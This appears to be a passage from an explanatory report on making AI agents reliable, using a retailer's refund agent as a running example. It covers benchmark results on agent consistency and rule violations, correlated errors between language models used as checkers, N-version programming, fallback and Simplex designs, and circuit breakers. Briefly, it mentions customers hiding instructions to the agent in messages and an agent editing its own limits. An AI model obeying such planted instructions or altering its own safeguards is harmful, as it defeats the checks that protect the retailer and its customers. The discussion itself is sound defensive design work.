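Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score alone for predictability. They leave safety out because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare disasters. If 5% of runs break a rule and their average severity weight is 0.5, the safety score is 0.975. This score has some of the same weakness, because an agent that does serious harm in one run out of 100 still gets 0.99.

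### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of their benchmarks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues used to study corrupt success. Other researchers had found faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

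Faulty answer keys distort calibration scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confident and correct but marked wrong looks overconfident. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, part of the study's online dashboard, shows Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.8% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.56 on all 50 tasks, but 71.8% and 0.77 on the 26 sound ones.

For the paper, researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where the model allowed it. They had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried customer. They also made tools fail at random and changed data formats. When an agent finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. More sophisticated methods exist, but some need internal probabilities that companies renting these models usually cannot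 see, and others add cost or require training data. Finally, they used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount.

In late November 2026, the dashboard's front page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still covered the same 15 models. The newest dated from April and May 2026, so the page had no results for the stronger models released since. The table shows six of the 15 on the airline tasks, with figures from the Google page and from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Higher figures are better in every column except the last.

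| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 6% |
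| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out that other differences between the benchmarks explain the gap. If they are right, the retailer's agent, which works with a few tools and a written policy, should behave more like the airline agents.

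Outcome consistency was low compared with what the models could do. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly, nearly twice GPT-5.2's 33.2%, but Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists their outcome consistency as 0.60 and 0.58. The least accurate of the 15 models answered 12.9% correctly and had a consistency score of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers think that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order.

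On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy and outcome consistency scores match 62 successes in 78 runs, with mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. That implies three runs per task instead of the five described in the paper, and the other scores in the table also fit three runs. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks. The improvement in consistency between the two models is therefore a difference of one task, although GPT-5.5 succeeded in 15 more of the 78 runs. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customer.

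Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but the test of failing tools was fairly gentle. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail. In their published pseudocode, the test software then retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore have to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. A score near 1 doesn't show that the retailer's agent could handle an afternoon without the payment system.

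Rewording caused more trouble, reducing Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA by 31%, though GPT-5.5 lost none on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom the agent has. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can start the wrong web search and make every later step wrong.

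Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination did not improve as much. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 for calibration against 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its discrimination was lower, at 0.57 against 0.77. The newer model's confidence is closer to its overall success rate but a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. For the airline tasks, the paper's main text reports that discrimination has generally improved. However, its appendix describes most models' confidence on these tasks as no better than chance at identifying the tasks they got right, with modest success only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.52 in the table fits that description well, but GPT-5.5's 0.72 is hard to reconcile with it.

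Newer models broke rules far less often. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, while the 2026 models in the table did so in 3% to 6%. The most common violation across all models was financial, meaning a charge or refund of the wrong amount. These errors matter a good deal to a retailer, but they are among the easier ones to guard against because ordinary code can compare a refund with the price on the order. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity weight was 0.6, a little worse than medium, though that average is based on only about five runs.

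### How far the findings hold

Two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do, so reliability needs its own measure unless a model is always right. Rabanser and colleagues accept that exception, but argue that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Separate measurement does matter less as accuracy rises. For an agent that is right 98% of the time, the chance that eight runs all succeed is between 85% and 98%, and at 99.9% accuracy it is at least 99.2%. But at 98% the retailer still has 200 errors a day, and it matters whether they fall on one recognisable kind of request or on random customers.

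Varied behaviour can also be an advantage. An agent that always suggests the same ideas is no use for brainstorming, and one that tries another route when a search fails may succeed more often. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight their metrics or leave some out. The choice is fairly easy for refunds, where the same claim should get the same decision but the wording of the reply can vary. The order of the steps hardly matters, except that the identity check must come before the payment.

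A more serious criticism of the overall score affects the headline finding. Claude 3 Haiku gets an overall reliability of 0.70 on the airline tasks while failing about four in five of them, and GPT-5.5 gets 0.89. Haiku scores slightly higher for robustness, 0.98 against 0.97, because an agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose. Since the weakest models start so high, a line showing reliability over time is bound to look flatter than one showing accuracy. The separate metrics are better evidence, and the nearly unchanged consistency of GPT-5.5 on GAIA supports the researchers' view without relying on the averaged score.

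The researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective. For example, they instruct GPT-4o to rate an exposure of personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but their scoring then converts that range to medium, with a weight of 0.5. They also acknowledge that a language model acting as judge has its own reliability problems, and they plan to add safety measures that people have checked.

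The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. It also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another scaffold could change the results. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues call their framework a starting point, to be used alongside human oversight, trials in a closed test environment and monitoring.

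The final version of the study also corrected two problems in the preprint. The original consistency formula scored any task 0 if its runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five counted the same as a near-even split. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file stored with the question or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Because of these corrections, the preprint's consistency scores are not comparable with the ones given here.

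How much consistency a company needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use.

The retailer could measure its own agent's consistency by running, say, 500 past requests five times each, with payments switched off and a simulated customer answering the agent's questions. That comes to 2,500 runs, a quarter of a day's traffic. Staff would need to decide the right answer only once per request, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each. Each request could then change the consistency score by at most 0.002, whereas one mixed result on the airline benchmark changes the score there by about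 0.03.

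## Redundancy and the assumption of independent failures

When a part isn't reliable enough, engineers often add another that does the same job. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together, and the usual calculation assumes that their failures are independent. The retailer would be relying on that assumption if it used a second model to check its refund agent, or took a vote among three models.

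### Steps in series

Steps are in series when a task succeeds only if every one of them works. To find the reliability of the whole task, engineers multiply the reliabilities of the steps. For an agent that takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so the agent fails on about 18% of tasks. To bring the whole task up to 99%, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time.

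This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute both assumptions for long texts, where critics of language models have used the formula to predict that accuracy must collapse as the text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors cluster, that models often correct themselves later in a text, and that only a few words carry much risk. They divide a text of n tokens (words or parts of words) into k key tokens and the rest, each group with its own error rate:

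P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If k stops growing as the text gets longer, and errors on the other tokens become very rare, reliability levels off. The argument is a synthesis of other researchers' results, and nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark. It also concerns tokens rather than tool calls.

The point about repair does apply to agents. If the refund agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and it completes 20 steps correctly 90% of the time. The agent can repeat an order lookup but can't take back a payment, so it has to correct payment mistakes before it sends the money.

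The success rate of the whole task also depends on whether errors cluster in the same runs. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 80% of the time when no run contains two errors, and 99% of the time when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Independent errors would give 82%, which is close to the worst case. The retailer should measure how often whole tasks succeed and use the formula mainly to estimate what it would gain by removing a step.

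### Voting and backups

Shared failures have the opposite effect on backups. Suppose three versions of a system vote, and each is wrong with probability p. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If their failures were independent, a majority vote of the three would fail about 3 times in a trillion. Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three refund models, each with a 2% error rate, would make about 12 errors a day instead of 200.

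If their errors are not independent, the same three models voting together could make anywhere from 0 to 300 errors a day. They cast 600 wrong votes a day in total, and a wrong decision takes at least two. The vote is always right if no two models are ever wrong about the same request, but if wrong votes always come in pairs, it makes 300 errors a day, more than any one model makes alone.

Butler and Finelli explain that independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults when the parts have separate housings, power supplies and shielding. Programming mistakes come from reasoning, so physical separation does not make them independent. In ultrareliable systems, joint failures of any two programs must be at least as rare as failures of the whole system, so the same limits on testing apply to these joint failures.

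Comparing two models' answers is also less useful for refunds, because the only choices are to pay or refuse. If both models are wrong, they must have given the same answer, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. On a question with many possible answers, two wrong models may disagree, and the disagreement would reveal a problem.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other.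 Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on 99.03%. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 130 such inputs. Four or more programs failed together on 361 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

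About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student handled only one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared in programs from both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

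Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. Counting joint failures is the only sure way to find out how often two systems fail together.

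Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, who helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students. These critics objected that the programmers were students working to no common standard, that 200 test cases were too few, and that the experiment counted a majority failure even when the failed programs gave different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson point out that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, against 0.27 in one of the critics' experiments, though they concede that the inputs there may have been harder. The 200 cases were a final screen after the students' own testing. A system that produces no usable answer has also failed, even if its programs' wrong outputs differ. The critics had reported few identical faults in their own programs but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA team that included one of the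 critics later ran that test on 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence.

Bishop (1995) raises a better objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. When the others are all false, errors in several programs show up at once, even if they are unrelated. Bishop estimates that this could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as they would be if failures were independent, so the experiment may be close to a worst case.

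Results were mixed in experiments with less of this masking. In the NASA study, voting among three programs cut the failure rate of a single program by a factor of only four on average, though 60% to 80% of the possible trios had no failures. In a later flight-control experiment, with a better-managed specification and far more testing, voting cut failures by a factor of 13, or 58 if the voter's ability to correct errors during a run is included.

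Specifications were the main source of shared faults across the early experiments. In one reactor project, they accounted for 12 of the original 104 faults but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson did not blame their own specification, because an earlier project had already used and corrected it. Bishop concludes that diverse programs can supplement careful quality control but cannot replace it. Where the requirements may be wrong, he considers a protective system that works in a different way a better investment. If the retailer's staff wrongly refused claims for broken crockery, three classifiers trained on their past decisions will probably refuse them too.

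### Correlated errors in language models

Different companies train language models on overlapping collections of text, so there is reason to expect the models to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

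Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and architectures differed. A company's name is a poor guide to whether two models will make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

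These percentages don't show how often both models are wrong, which is the figure the refund department needs. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a tempting wrong option is still a shared cause of failure, and refund claims contain similar temptations, such as a plausible story.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. A judge that compares another model's answers with its own will mark any mistake they share as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An older, cheaper model set to check the refund agent could therefore flag correct decisions that it would have got wrong itself.

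In one hiring simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had selected applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been weak, so the figure may include justified rejections as well as errors. But for a strong applicant whom the models misjudge, applying to another firm offers less of a second chance than it appears to.

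Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and formed voting groups from the rest. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a vote of three 90%, and a vote of five 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs in a group came from one model, these shares dropped to 27% and 24%. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pairing of models, at 97%, was less reliable than its stronger member alone, at 98%.

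The models were not the strongest available, and the researchers had excluded very easy and very hard problems. But the contest problems had precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, which should make independent failures more likely than with refunds. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying mistake, so different failure patterns do not always mean that the programs are diverse.

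Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905, the average was about 0.75, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. The vote would have scored about 0.98 if the models' errors had been independent, but when models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models, since the vote beat 11 of the 15.

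They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group knows the answers. That is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Estimating a number allows errors to cancel instead of merely outvoting each other, but this helped very little in Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They had 15 small and medium-sized models estimate hard-to-know quantities, and averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. Most of the error was the same in every copy's answer to a given question. If a share ρ of the variation in error is common to all N answers, the group is worth only

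N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ at 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Teams of thirty reduced the typical error by 1.7%, when independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more alike, reducing the spread within a team by 93%, but left the shared error where it was. Agreement after a discussion between models is therefore not evidence that they are right.

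### When voting works

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling one model several times and taking its most common answer. Arithmetic slips tend to differ between attempts, like those of the erratic refund agent described earlier, but a model that lacks a fact makes the same error every time, and voting does not remove it.

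A vote can also protect against one very bad version. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with programs that AI coding agents wrote. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screen. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

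Despite this, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for voting. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Discarding it would have reduced the average to about 173 without any voting. Voting still helps a firm that cannot tell in advance which version is bad.

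Choosing models for their differences may improve the result a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by running pairs of their answers to the same open-ended prompts through a file-compression program, since answers that share patterns compress better together. After correcting for length and for how often each character appears, they used the scores to pick varied groups of five. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers on other tasks than groups of similar ability. The method needs no marked answers, so a retailer could use it to draw up a shortlist before paying staff to judge any requests.

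### What makes a second check independent

A check isn't independent just because another supplier provides it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, lists six things that a maker and its checker may share. The table applies the list to refunds.

| What the two may share | How this could cause a joint failure | A more independent check |
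|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn from past staff decisions that were wrong | A model fitted to cases that senior staff have judged again |
| Base model | Both misread the same unusual wording | A model from another family, after a count of joint failures |
| Training procedure and supplier | The checker prefers answers in its own style | A model from another supplier that doesn't see the agent's reasoning |
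| Tools and context | Both read the courier's wrong delivery date | The warehouse's own record of the parcel |
| Method | Both believe a well-written false story | A rule that compares the payment with the order |
| Standard of correctness | Both follow a refund policy that is out of date | A check of the policy by the manager who owns it |

Fixed rules, such as the earlier checks for wrong amounts and duplicate refunds, are especially useful because they don't make a language model's typical errors. A nightly ledger reconciliation can also match every payment against an order and a return, and list any without a match. If a customer hides instructions to the agent in a message, they might also mislead a second model that processes the message, but the reconciliation doesn't use the message at all. It does use the order and return records, so it is no longer independent if the agent can edit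 them.

Ghanem explains that such rules are limited because they find only the faults they were written to find. A reconciliation will catch a double payment every time, but it cannot show whether a vase was already broken when it arrived. A human reviewer could provide a second check on claims like that, but reading the model's answer first can make the reviewer's errors resemble the model's.

### A second model checking refunds

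Suppose the retailer has a second model decide every request without seeing the agent's decision. If the two agree, the decision stands; otherwise, the request goes to staff. Knight and Leveson note that the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used a similar arrangement, in which two different programs ran side by side. If their outputs differed by enough, the system was disconnected and backup procedures took over.

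The second model also makes 200 errors a day. If its errors were independent of the agent's, both would be wrong on 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 requests a day, and the check would expose 196 of the agent's 200 mistakes. But some requests are harder than others. Suppose 500 of the day's requests are unusual damage claims, and each model gets 30% of them wrong:

| Type of request | Requests a day | Agent wrong | Second model wrong | Both wrong |
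|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Unusual damage claim | 500 | 150 | 150 | 45 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 45 |

The table assumes that the models fail independently within each type of request. Even so, they are both wrong 45 times a day instead of 4. Ghanem expresses the difference, following earlier work on N-version programming, as

P(both wrong) = P(agent wrong) × P(second model wrong) + covariance,

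where the covariance measures how far the two models find the same requests difficult. Here it is 0.0041, and the equation reads 0.0045 = 0.0004 + 0.0041. With a third model of the same kind, a majority vote would make about 109 errors a day, not the 12 that the simple formula gives.

Models trained on the same past decisions will probably do worse than this. If they share 100 of their 200 errors, the check exposes only half of the agent's mistakes. Disagreements also fall from 310 a day to 200, so staff have less to do and the system appears to be working better. The retailer can't detect the problem by reviewing disagreements, because the models agree on every error they share.

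To measure joint failure, it needs a set of past requests for which staff have settled the right answer without seeing either model's decision. It runs both models on the set and counts the errors of each and the errors they share. Bishop divides the rate of joint failures by the rate that independence predicts, and calls the result the dependency factor:

D = P(both wrong) / (P(agent wrong) × P(second model wrong))

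A factor of 1 means independence. In the table, the factor is 45/4, or about 11. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 14 joint errors, enough to rule out independence but too few to estimate the factor precisely. If staff instead judge 500 unusual damage claims, they should find about 45 joint errors in 25 hours of work. The retailer should also calculate the factor separately for each type of request, because a value well above 1 among the damage claims would mean that the general difficulty of those claims does not fully explain the joint errors.

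For a second model that reviews the agent's decisions instead of making its own, Ghanem proposes comparing the share of the agent's real errors it misses with the share it misses of errors that testers plant and that did not come from the agent. A checker that misses 60% of the agent's errors and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3. If the retailer relied on the planted-error rate, it would expect 40 mistakes a day to get through, but the true number would be 120.

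The most accurate candidate isn't always the best checker. Suppose one model makes 200 errors a day and shares 100 of them with the agent, while another makes 300 and shares only 40. The second would expose 60 more of the agent's errors, but it would also send staff 420 disagreements a day instead of 200. At three minutes each, that is 11 more hours of work a day, or 11 minutes for each extra error exposed. Before paying for either, the retailer should test the strongest available model on its own, as Nogueira and colleagues advise, because replacing the agent may remove more errors than checking it.

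Evidence from outside the customer's message is likely to help more than a third model with the 45 joint errors that remain in the first example. The warehouse can inspect a returned item and record whether the damage fits the claim. If it inspects the items behind 30 of those 45 errors and identifies 25, 20 errors are left. This check works mainly for wrongful payments, since a customer whose claim was refused may never send the item back. It also takes days, so the retailer would have to hold the refund until the item arrives or accept that it will find some errors only after paying.

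## Fallbacks, safe states and declining to decide

Even with a good second check, the refund agent will sometimes be wrong or out of service. The retailer therefore needs a fallback, such as a queue for staff, a simpler program or a message asking the customer to wait. The retailer can also use a fallback for a single request that the agent declines to decide.

### What happens after a fault

Car engineers have several terms for how a system behaves after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that publications often used these terms inconsistently or without defining them. Its definitions start from the safe state, in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". The last column of the table applies its terms to refunds.

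| Term | Behaviour after a fault | If the agent loses its order database |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps working safely at normal performance or better | A second live database takes over and customers notice nothing |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps working safely, but below normal performance | The agent decides more slowly, using the warehouse's records |
| Fail-safe | Stops working and moves to a defined, safe condition | The agent stops and puts requests in a queue |
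| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay in a safe state | The agent pays claims without checking the orders |

Engineers often call fail-degraded behaviour "graceful degradation". One example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed.

These terms apply to a stated fault or combination of faults. An agent that stops safely when its database goes down may keep paying when the database returns the wrong customer's orders. Stolte and colleagues also assume that the specification is sufficient and that faults are distinct events. When an agent misjudges a claim about a broken vase, no such fault has occurred, so the agent can be fail-safe for every fault on the engineers' list and still make its 200 wrong decisions a day.

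### Degrading gracefully or failing obviously

Graceful degradation is useful because people often depend on a service continuing. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) argues that shutting down safely is no longer enough for new car systems. A car can keep its critical functions running by restarting them on computers that less important functions were using, which requires less spare hardware than duplicating everything. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) describes a design for language-model agents that switches to a stored copy of the data when the main source fails.

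Bainbridge took the opposite view, that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. A stored copy of the order database could hide a fault from the retailer in this way. If the copy dates from last night, it doesn't contain this morning's refunds, and the agent may pay some of them again. Customers get their answers as usual and staff see nothing wrong.

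The two views are compatible if the service degrades gently for customers and staff can easily see that it has degraded. The retailer could set off an alarm when the agent switches to stored data, label every decision made from that data, and stop the agent after two hours if nobody has restored the database. This is harder with learned systems because they can also degrade without switching to a fallback. An agent that fails to retrieve the refund policy may still write a fluent, confident reply, so ordinary code should check that the retrieval succeeded.

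### When stopping also does harm

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to be stabilised instead. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She thought engineers should not build the process if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Many business processes, like an aircraft in flight, cannot stop without causing harm, though they usually allow more time to respond. If payroll stops, employees may miss their rent, so paying last month's amounts and correcting them later is probably safer than paying nothing. If a fraud check stops, a shop can accept every order and lose money to thieves, or refuse every order and turn away honest customers. Accepting small orders and holding large ones limits both harms.

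Car standards don't help much in choosing between these harms. Stolte and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, counts only harm to people's health and excludes damage to property or reputation. They add that a safe state depends on neighbouring systems, since other drivers have to adapt when an automated car pulls over. Similarly, the call centre has to adapt when the refund agent stops.

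The retailer can at least compare the costs. Suppose a faulty update raises the agent's error rate from 2% to 10%, and a wrong decision costs $100. Running it for another day adds 800 errors, or $80,000. Stopping it for the day makes 10,000 customers wait, so stopping is cheaper if the delay costs less than $8 per customer. The second day of waiting will probably cost more than the first, so a pause may stop being a safe state after a few days.

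### A simple system behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller they cannot fully verify, by putting a simple, trusted one behind it. Its originator, Lui Sha, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that somebody has:

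1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any.
2. A timer limits how long it may take.
3. A short, verified check establishes whether the result is in order.
4. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is. No such check exists for most refund decisions, because finding out whether a claim is valid is the whole task. Sha had a similar problem with physical controllers, where it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. He accepted any command that would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it stable, and rejected the rest. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, its secondary software uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft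 should stay within the range the secondary software can handle.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to neural networks that controlled a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The network was in control by default. A monitor on a separate, protected part of the computer switched to a simpler controller when the machine's behaviour looked unsafe. In both experiments, the switch prevented faults that the network would otherwise have caused.

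The simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so it doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

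For refunds, the agent would be the complex controller. Before each payment, ordinary code would run the earlier checks for duplicate refunds and wrong amounts, and confirm that the day's total was within a limit. If the agent kept failing these checks, the retailer's old rule-based program would take over, paying the claims that meet its rules and sending everything else to staff. Sha says the simple part must run in time, work correctly under all the faults it is meant to cover, and be protected from corruption by faults in the complex part. The agent should therefore be unable to edit the limits or the rules.

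This arrangement limits losses but does little about ordinary errors, because a wrongful $40 payment passes every check. The checks also have to come before the payment, because money that has left the account is hard to get back, whereas a pendulum that starts to tip can still be caught. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe simple controller can be difficult to build, but nobody could write refund rules that are provably right about every claim. The rule program is tolerable as a backup mainly because it sends unclear cases to people instead of refusing them.

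Engineers also have to decide when to switch back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design the simple controller stays in control permanently once it takes over, and that few researchers had studied switching back. Nesti and colleagues do switch back, but warn that alternating between two controllers can itself cause instability. One remedy is to set different thresholds for leaving and returning. The retailer might remove the agent when its error rate in sampled cases exceeds 5% and reinstate it only when its error rate on a test set is below 2.5%.

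### Limits that stop a runaway system

A software circuit breaker sits between a system and a service it calls. It counts failed calls and, once they pass a set number, "opens" and blocks all calls. After a waiting period it lets one trial call through, and if that succeeds it closes again. Without a breaker, an agent that keeps retrying a failing payment service can make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for networks of agents, where one failure can spread to many others.

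A circuit breaker can also count money instead of failed calls. If the retailer pays 8,000 refunds a day averaging $50, it spends about $17,000 an hour. With a limit of $35,000 an hour, a fault that multiplied payments by 100 would trip the breaker in just over a minute. The limit would not catch a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, since 200 extra wrong payments would add only $10,000 a day. It would also need to be higher after Christmas, when returns rise, or it would stop a system that was working properly.

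Knight Capital, a US broker, had no effective limit of this kind on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled. Knight had installed new code on its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing it again.

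When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

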